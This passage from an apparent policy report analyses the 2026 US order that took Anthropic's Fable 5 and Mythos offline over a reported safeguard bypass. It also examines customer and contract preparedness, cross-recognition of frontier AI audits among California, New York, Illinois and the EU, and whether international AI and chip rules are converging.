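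### The government's case and Anthropic's

Lutnick said he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report by Freifeld and Shepardson. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, summarised by Rozenshtein, in which the order was a last resort. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and that when the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the company refused.

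Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, one that unlocks a specific behaviour rather than a whole class of dangerous ones. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a general bypass. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

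After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but it named the models, and Amazon or the government could repeat the test. The result is good evidence that Amazon's finding gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to do something worse, and officials had to decide within days of the release.

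Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and indicated that CAISI, the federal testing centre, does such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what justified a worldwide shutdown. The government could settle much of this question by publishing a redacted version of its evaluation.

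Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to take a bypass seriously. Semafor reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June. This suggests that officials wanted more control over releases generally, although Anthropic is the only developer known to have received such an order.

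Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to limit it. The order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a British hospital, which could do nothing to qualify for access. Anthropic could instead have required extra checks for any user doing risky cybersecurity work.

### Users and governments abroad

According to Maldonado, British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, businesses and researchers had lost a tool they relied on. Axios reports that losing the models also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The first partial release didn't help most of them, because the approved institutions were American. Anthropic was still discussing access for other international partners when Fable 5 returned.

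Semafor reports that European and other allied officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, but none is reported to have secured an exemption. They had little leverage because the order bound an American company and gave foreign governments no right to a hearing. Semafor also reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The US government may therefore want to restrict access for some companies in allied countries.

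### Preparing for another order

A developer usually knows which company holds an account and roughly where its users are, but can't tell a user's nationality from either. A German engineer working in Chicago looks like any other user there. Checking hundreds of millions of passports would be slow and intrusive, so it would be more realistic to ask business customers to certify who has access and to check identities only for the most capable models. Governments could also write orders that are easier to follow. For example, the 26 June letter approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so Anthropic no longer had to sort those users by nationality.

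Customers need to know where they use a model, which can be difficult. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for internal tools, agents and suppliers' products that send requests to a restricted model, including software that switches automatically to the newest model. A US company could otherwise give its foreign employees access without realising it. The firm also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one.

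Customers can rely on a fallback model only if they have tested it beforehand. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available in June, so many customers could switch without changing supplier, but a future order could cover all of a developer's models. A hospital, for example, needs to know before an emergency whether its backup handles medical records differently. Greenberg Traurig warns that a switch may need its own review of data handling, customer commitments and industry rules.

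Contracts should explicitly cover a government-ordered shutdown of a model. Legion claims in its complaint that it has a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm to its business as "existential". A contract can't override an export order, but it can require prompt notice and a refund of unused fees, and let the customer switch suppliers without a penalty.

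Developers and officials also need named contacts who can act at any hour. In June the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw or had never received proper evidence of one. A written report to a designated security team, with a reply deadline, would at least have established who knew what. Anthropic has since said it will keep a 24-hour watch on its main channels for reporting bypasses. A similar 24-hour office for legal orders would need authority to shut down a model and lawyers who could challenge an order the same night.

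The return to service is the hardest part to arrange in advance, because the government and the developer need to agree on what counts as fixed. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on how much it adds to existing tools. Developers have an interest in low scores, so a body such as CAISI would need to do the scoring for it to carry much weight in a dispute.

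Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for assessing these risks and proportionate remedies. With an agreed risk scale, a low score could lead to a deadline for a fix, a middling score to limits on one ability or group of users, and only the highest to a shutdown. The order could then name the test the developer has to pass and give officials a few days to check the repair, with access returning automatically if officials miss that deadline.

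## Agreements that let one jurisdiction's check count in another

The United States took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without any other government's agreement. Governments also mostly check models separately, so a developer that has satisfied the AI Office in Brussels still has to satisfy California, even where both ask for the same test results.

Medicines regulators have largely solved the problem of duplicate factory inspections. American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same drug factories. In 2017 the US and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections, and by July 2019 the US regulator had assessed and accepted the inspectorates of every EU member state. The arrangement works because both sides look for much the same things, have examined each other's inspectors, and can still visit a factory themselves if something looks wrong.

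BIS's licence exception for countries with equivalent export controls uses a similar idea, but it excludes AI chips. The closest provisions for AI models are clauses in the American state laws.

### Clauses that recognise another law

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent" to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and it counts as meeting the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal one.

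New York adopted the same mechanism, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Legislature's text also requires a developer that takes the federal route to send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal officials. California's clause doesn't require this, so a developer could satisfy California law with a report that the state never receives.

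The Illinois clause covers more, since it can apply to the whole act, including the framework and audit duties. But it is harder to use, because under the Illinois General Assembly's text the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer counts as compliant only to the extent that it follows the federal standard, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), and breaking that standard also breaks Illinois law. The state's Attorney General could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

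These clauses have little effect so far because Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan might have qualified. According to Dunne, it would have had developers report safety incidents to the director of CAISI, the federal testing centre, and CAISI would also have licensed outside auditors. But the draft would have overridden other state laws too, so the clauses would have had little use. They would matter more under a federal law that left stronger state rules in force.

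The clauses recognise only federal rules. A report to New York doesn't count in California, and neither does one to Brussels.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February, would have gone much further. (Illinois later enacted a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety *Measures* Act.) Cunningham's bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's similar rules would have been enough too.

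Illinois would have given the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) more weight in a lawsuit over mass deaths than the EU gives it in ordinary enforcement. That was probably too generous to developers, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the AI Act.

The EU has its own recognition rule, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows foreign bodies to certify these systems for the EU market if the bodies meet EU requirements or an equivalent and the EU has an agreement with their country. *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements. The rule doesn't extend to general-purpose models, so an Illinois auditor couldn't use it to check a frontier model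 for the AI Office.

The EU code is more flexible about evidence. Signatories don't have to repeat a risk assessment that is still appropriate, and may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. The three states also require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards. A detailed standard for testing frontier models could therefore achieve part of what a treaty would, by letting developers give every authority results in the same form.

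### One evidence file for three authorities

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2028 and keeps one evidence file for the EU model report, the California transparency report and the Illinois audit.

| Item in the file | EU model report | California transparency report | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts and intended uses | Needed | Needed | Auditor checks that the developer published them |
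| Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Full results | Summary | Auditor checks that the developer did the tests it promised |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Needed | Not needed | Probably relevant only if the framework promises it |
| Reasons why the risk is acceptable | Needed | No separate section | Auditor checks that the developer followed its own process |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any that are available | Only how far evaluators were involved | Evidence of whether the developer kept its promises |
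| Dated approvals and internal records | Some, such as who is responsible for which risk | Not needed | Central |
| Illinois auditor's finding | No legal effect | No legal effect | Needed |

The developer can run most tests once and use the results three times. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it can publish the required information inside a larger document, such as the "system card" that many developers release with a model. Illinois also allows this but requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which California doesn't. A developer that uses a machine-readable format can publish one document for both states.

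The AI Office can't reuse an Illinois auditor's conclusions. The auditor decides whether the developer substantially complied with the state's rules, but in the EU report the developer has to show that the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office could therefore still find the risk unacceptable after a clean audit.

The developer must also keep more than one version of its documents for confidentiality reasons. The AI Office and the Illinois auditor see unredacted material, but the developer can leave trade secrets and security details out of the documents it publishes in California. For five years, it must keep the original text of anything it redacts.

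The EU deadlines also start much earlier. If the developer notifies the Commission on 5 July 2027 that its planned training run will exceed the compute threshold, it must confirm its EU framework by 2 August and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. California's transparency report isn't due until the model's release, seven months later. The Illinois auditor might not start reviewing the records until autumn 2028, so the developer has to keep dated records for well over a year.

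### OpenAI's combined framework

OpenAI (2026) tried to combine some of these documents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May. The document is both the framework that California law requires of the company and the public summary of its EU framework. The full EU framework is a separate document.

The combined definition of "systemic risk" includes California's catastrophic risks and the EU's four categories. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which only the EU requires it to assess, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. That may be right for influence operations, but this approach leaves the EU-only part of the document much less developed than the rest.

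OpenAI also limits some of its promises to the EU. It commits to updating its reports when a model's risks change materially, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act, and it promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework only "for the EU Code of Practice". These limits are sensible because California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, so a promise made for the EU could otherwise become enforceable in California. The same risk gives any developer with a combined framework a reason to keep it vague. For instance, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

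Responsibility for compliance also stays divided. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks for EU purposes, is responsible for the EU code. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which exceeds legal requirements in places. If OpenAI gave Illinois only the newer document, the auditor might never check the stricter promises in the older one.

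The combined framework saves OpenAI some writing, but no government has agreed to accept another's judgement of it. Within the United States, OpenAI has also suggested a different solution, proposing in June 2026 a federal framework that would codify the recent state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### What the international arrangements bind anyone to do

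| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | Bearing on chips, audits or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies, including a few Chinese ones | None | Safety frameworks, and a promise to hold back models that are too risky |
| Network of government testing institutes (2024) | Founded by nine countries and the EU | None | Joint tests, but no duty to accept the results |
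| G7 reporting framework (2025) | G7 countries and the EU; companies elsewhere can also take part | None | Companies' published accounts of their own practices |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan | Binds those that ratify it | General duties to manage risk; no chip controls or shared audits |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all member states | None | Advice and discussion |
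| US-China talks | Two governments | Mostly political promises | A pause in one US export rule |

The Seoul commitments had the most direct effect on companies. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. About a dozen had published a framework by the end of 2025, and nobody could penalise the rest. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a similar document.

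The testing network comes closest to a shared check. Its founders were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Members have run joint exercises to compare their testing methods, which is useful because a small change in a prompt or setting can change a score. The British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, before its release. Most members can't compel a developer to do anything. The EU's AI Office can, but it has no duty to accept another institute's result. The EU code mentions the network only as a possible source of information about risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose.

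Under the G7 framework, companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among these arrangements. It requires countries that ratify it to have measures for assessing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but each country decides this for itself. The treaty exempts activities that protect national security.

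The UN panel's mandate is to summarise the science without prescribing policy, and it excludes military uses of AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition, so the US government is unlikely to treat the panel's findings as a reason to restrict an American model.

Talks between the United States and China have changed chip rules more than safety rules. BIS first suspended its ownership rule for companies on the Entity List in November 2025, as part of a trade truce. Their clearest joint statement on safety is still from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments don't appear to have agreed to accept each other's model tests.

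### Withdrawing a model across a border

None of these arrangements obliges one government to carry out another's order to withdraw a model. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's regulatory penalties, and the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which the EU and Britain have joined, excludes administrative matters. If the European Commission ordered a model's withdrawal, it couldn't count on a California court to make the developer obey.

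Governments rely instead on the subsidiaries, staff or assets a developer has in their territory. The Commission could fine OpenAI Ireland Limited without help from an American court. But stopping the model outside the EU would require the developer's agreement or a separate order from Washington. American officials would need their own legal basis for that order, and the one they used against Anthropic is disputed. A small developer with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore the Commission, which would then have to try to block access to the model.

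Governments could still benefit from a modest agreement to share the evidence behind a withdrawal order and to tell each other within a day whether they will issue a matching one. Each would decide for itself, but a government facing a fast-moving attack would quickly know whether it had to act alone.

### Why a government might refuse

Secrecy makes it hard for one jurisdiction to accept another's check. The NSA's benchmarks for hacking ability are classified, so US officials could tell their EU counterparts that a model had passed but not what the test involved. An Illinois auditor who couldn't copy the developer's documents could show a European official little beyond a conclusion.

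Such agreements are even harder to reach between rivals. A thorough evaluation may require access to a model's weights and to versions without safeguards, which a foreign intelligence service would also want. The United States is very unlikely to let Chinese officials test an American model that way, or to accept their word that a Chinese model is safe.

Governments also require different amounts of proof before they act. A well-supported concern is enough in the EU, while the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require that an incident has already happened. If each government had to enforce the others' orders, the one that required the least proof could shut down a model in all of their jurisdictions.

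Automatic acceptance would also encourage developers to choose the most lenient checker. Medicines regulators avoided this by assessing each other's inspectors before relying on them. Another government could start with the AI Office's proposed scores for outside evaluators and agree to accept reports only from those above a certain score.

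## Judging whether the rules are converging

Rules converge when they start out different and become more alike. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, stress the importance of tracking rules over time. Analysts who don't may assume that one government influenced another when both made the same choice independently.

| Kind of rule | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
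|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The United States restricts AI chips for China, on its own | The UK also controls some AI chips; the Netherlands and Japan control chipmaking machines | The US, EU, UK and Malaysia all have rules on AI chips; the US also restricts remote access |
| Audits and tests | No law written for frontier models | China checks public chatbots; the EU has passed its AI Act, but the duties for frontier models don't yet apply | EU, Californian and South Korean duties apply; New York's and some of Illinois's start on 1 January 2027 |
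| Withdrawal | No power written for frontier models | China can suspend a public AI service; the EU's power exists only on paper | The EU can use its power; South Korea can order a company to stop a breach; the US has used export law |

On the five-part test, the chip rules have converged most on their trigger, because the US, the EU and Malaysia measure a chip's performance the same way. All three rules are binding. The duties differ more, because whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the buyer's ownership under US rules and on links to weapons of mass destruction under Malaysia's. Verification has barely converged, since the US requires an independent laboratory test only for its China route and the others have no equivalent. Each country also sets its own penalties.

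There are now more powers to withdraw AI models, but they are still not much alike. The EU can order a withdrawal because of a risk, South Korea can do so only after a breach of its AI act, and China's power is mostly for enforcing rules on content. The penalties for disobeying also differ widely.

Audit and testing rules went from nothing to several laws in four years, so they need a closer comparison.

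### Frontier developer rules compared with California's

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duty | Verification | Penalty | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | No routine check | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York | Same | Close: more detail, faster reports | Same | Close: up to $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |
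| Illinois | Same | Close: faster reports | Stricter: annual audit | Close: same as New York | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| European Union | Wider: 10^25 FLOP, no revenue test | Partly similar: framework goes to the AI Office and covers more risks | Stricter: outside evaluators, and the AI Office can test models | Much higher: up to 3% of turnover | Act in force; code optional |
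| South Korea | Partly similar: 10^26 FLOP and two other conditions | Partly similar: manage risks and report the results | The ministry can investigate | Much lower: about $20,000 for ignoring an order | In force, with fines on hold |
| China | Different: services offered to the public | Different: mainly about content | Officials review some services before launch | Different: warnings or suspension | In force |
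| United Kingdom | None | None | Government tests, if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary |
| Japan | None | Guidance | Government tests, if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary, at least formally |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, South Korea has the same compute threshold as California, but its final decree also requires a model to be state of the art and to meet a test of how severe its risks are, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

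The EU entry for binding force is also hard to classify, because the detailed testing rules are in the optional code. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU's 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

Calling Japan's rules "voluntary" may understate their force. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But this is one person's account, and Japan's most demanding requirements apply to companies that sell AI to the government. This account therefore isn't much evidence about a foreign developer with no such contracts.

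The size of the penalty may matter more than small differences in the rules' wording. A large company has far more reason to take its framework seriously in Europe, where the maximum fine grows with its turnover, than in California.

The triggers also differ widely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as the states' threshold of 10^26. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so the true numbers are probably higher.

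### The text that three states share

The best evidence of convergence comes from California, New York and Illinois. KPMG's side-by-side comparison shows that all three define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Their definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident also match. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the New York and California texts as nearly identical.

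New York's law converged in the strict sense, because it started out different and then adopted California's definitions. According to CSIS, this change removed a rule that covered models distilled from larger ones if the distillation cost at least $5 million in compute. New York had already dropped its audit requirement, so the result was more uniform but in some ways weaker.

Dunne says the three laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". CSIS partly supports this, reporting that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts. But New York's governor insisted on many of the changes late in the process, so the laws' similarity is also partly the result of bargaining within that state.

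More states may follow California and New York. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces their text, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, although most other frontier bills in that session had additions of their own. Michigan's bill would break the pattern by using spending thresholds instead of a FLOP threshold. It would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in a year.

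The three laws also look unusual among state AI bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* compared the wording of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while legislators often repeated text from earlier bills in their own state. The sample ended before Illinois passed its law and New York amended its law, so it would miss much of the recent copying.

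### Studies that measure similarity

Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of rules outside the United States and China. They studied 19 countries and territories plus the EU, reading the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every relevant provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found no provision. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

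Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Their sample contained 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on all four subjects, but only 85 provisions (22%) were binding, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

The results on testing are particularly weak. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding. Ninety involved self-assessment, and most of those that named a type of test didn't say what counted as passing it. Of the 27 provisions on reporting incidents, three gave both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

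These results are good evidence of what the documents require, but they don't show what companies do. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU's rules look complete.

Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 states for national AI strategies and found 95 with one. They analysed 74 strategies that were publicly available in English, recording the goals, approaches and principles in each. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence". These findings are weak evidence for or against common rules, because strategies are statements of intent and support for ethical AI doesn't specify what a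 developer must do.

### How a count can mislead

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. This is limited evidence of consensus, because only three of the nine were state laws, and only California's was in force in early December 2026. The other six were California's vetoed SB 1047, bills still before the Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures, the voluntary Seoul commitments, a proposal by Anthropic, and the EU's code, which developers can decline to sign.

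Even the duty to publish isn't fully shared, because it is weaker in the EU code. The comparison also lists Illinois's usual deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

Counting provisions has the same problem. In the data from Schwab and colleagues, the United Kingdom has 44 relevant provisions, 12 of them binding, and South Korea has 16, eight of them binding. Some of South Korea's binding provisions put duties on developers of general-purpose models, but none of the United Kingdom's do, so South Korea has stronger rules for these developers despite having fewer provisions.

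The number of American bills is even less informative. Dunne counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which nearly 150 became law. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classifies one in four state AI bills as purely procedural, meaning they set up task forces, studies or reports. Tech Policy Press' *Making sense of AI policy using computational tools* describes an analysis in which more than 400 state bills involved task forces. Two states that each set up a committee have done something similar, but the committees give developers nothing to comply with. Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) reports that few of the 2025 bills imposed new rules on AI, but that many more of the 2026 bills would.

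A more useful measure is the number of duties that are in force, bind the developer and carry a penalty. Few jurisdictions have frontier AI duties that meet all three criteria, but the number has grown from zero since 2022.

### Why rules come to look alike

Some rules match because governments agreed on them. All EU member states accepted the chip controls that the Commission added to the common list in 2025, and none of them can now drop an item alone. Convergence by agreement is probably the most durable kind, but it is rare outside the EU. New York instead copied California's text, and each state can still amend its own version.

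Rules can also match because the same people advised on them. CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its approach and describes a "coevolution". The researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of another EU working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. The same few companies also lobbied in both places. Similar rules in the EU and California are therefore weaker evidence that the rules are right than they would be if two unconnected groups had written them.

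President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state laws and South Korea's decree now use the same threshold, and CSIS says it remains the reference point for most state bills.

Pressure from a dominant supplier better explains some of the chip rules. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), written from a Chinese perspective, argues that the United States is becoming the gatekeeper of computing power. Its main example is a leaked draft US rule that would have set conditions based on purchase size. If a company wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the company would have had to invest in American AI. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026 without publishing it.

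A withdrawn draft doesn't show that the pressure works, but the United Arab Emirates had already accepted similar terms. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. In 2025 the US authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia. Malaysia's use of item codes that mirror the American ones also fits with pressure as the explanation. Governments that align their rules under pressure may stop doing so if they can buy good enough chips elsewhere.

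Finally, similar laws can have opposing aims. Mariani writes in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that China broadly modelled its export control system on the American one. Both governments keep lists of restricted companies and require licences for sensitive goods. But the US uses its system to limit China's access to chips, and China has used its own to restrict minerals that American companies need. Making the two laws more alike would not bring the governments closer to a common safety rule.

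### Repeals, delays and federal override

Governments have also withdrawn or weakened rules. The US abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before enforcing it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Dunne says the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to repeal or narrow legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In July 2025, however, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

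According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This makes a binding international agreement on testing unlikely while he is president. But his administration restricted remote access to chips the same month and took two models offline in June, so it does support some strong controls on AI. It seems much more willing to restrict foreign access than to impose safety duties on American developers.

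Whether a federal override of state laws causes divergence depends on what replaces them. If Congress replaced three similar state laws with one national law that had the same duties, American rules would become more uniform. But Congress might instead cancel the state duties and enact weaker ones or none. The main federal proposals differ on whether stronger state laws should survive.

The EU's delays to its AI Act are weak evidence against a common baseline for frontier developers, because the EU did not delay its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation postponed the deadline for most stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) says the act will take full effect in 2028.

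The same package also made some rules stricter, expanding the restrictions on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). On that view, the EU has gained time without changing direction, though it could use the time to weaken the rules further.

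### The case that a baseline is forming

Only a few companies build frontier models, and most want to do business in both California and the EU, which already require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, write down how they manage them and report certain incidents. Ten of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no binding rules, but this may not matter much because the developers whose models people use there have to follow rules elsewhere. KPMG thinks the three state laws could become a "de facto" national standard in the United States.

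Dunne goes further and argues that American law is moving towards something comparable to the EU AI Act. This part of the argument is weaker because Dunne mainly compares a proposed federal law on frontier models with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, while conceding that the EU treats general-purpose models separately.

The baseline argument also depends on companies behaving the same way everywhere, and Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether they will. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give only European customers the full paperwork, since the extra documents are cheap compared with the model. The other side replies that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The first argument is probably right about reporting duties, and the second about safeguards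 in the model. OpenAI already limits some of its reporting promises to the EU, but it would have little reason to remove a safeguard against biological weapons from the version it sells in Brazil.

### The case that the rules are fragmenting

Mariani argues that national systems for controlling chip exports are replacing agreements between many countries. The US Entity List grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025. Companies may face Chinese retaliation if they obey American restrictions, or attract attention from US or EU officials if they keep their Chinese business. Because Chinese limits on rare earths also hurt European companies, Mariani expects the EU to become less willing to copy American controls that it sees as part of a US-China dispute.

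The argument that rules for models are fragmenting is that governments agree mainly on duties that cost developers little. Legislators have repeatedly dropped expensive or intrusive ones. According to CSIS, California amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote. New York dropped its audit requirement, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Illinois is an important exception, but its audit requirement doesn't take effect until 2028, and lobbyists want to change it before then.

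This argument is persuasive about verification, but the duties that survived matter more than it implies. A published framework gives regulators and employees something to hold a company to, even without an audit. How much that improves safety is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess in detail how the EU, South Korean and Californian requirements would affect companies' practices or actual harm. The first Illinois audits and the first EU evaluation of a model should provide better evidence than further comparison of legal texts.
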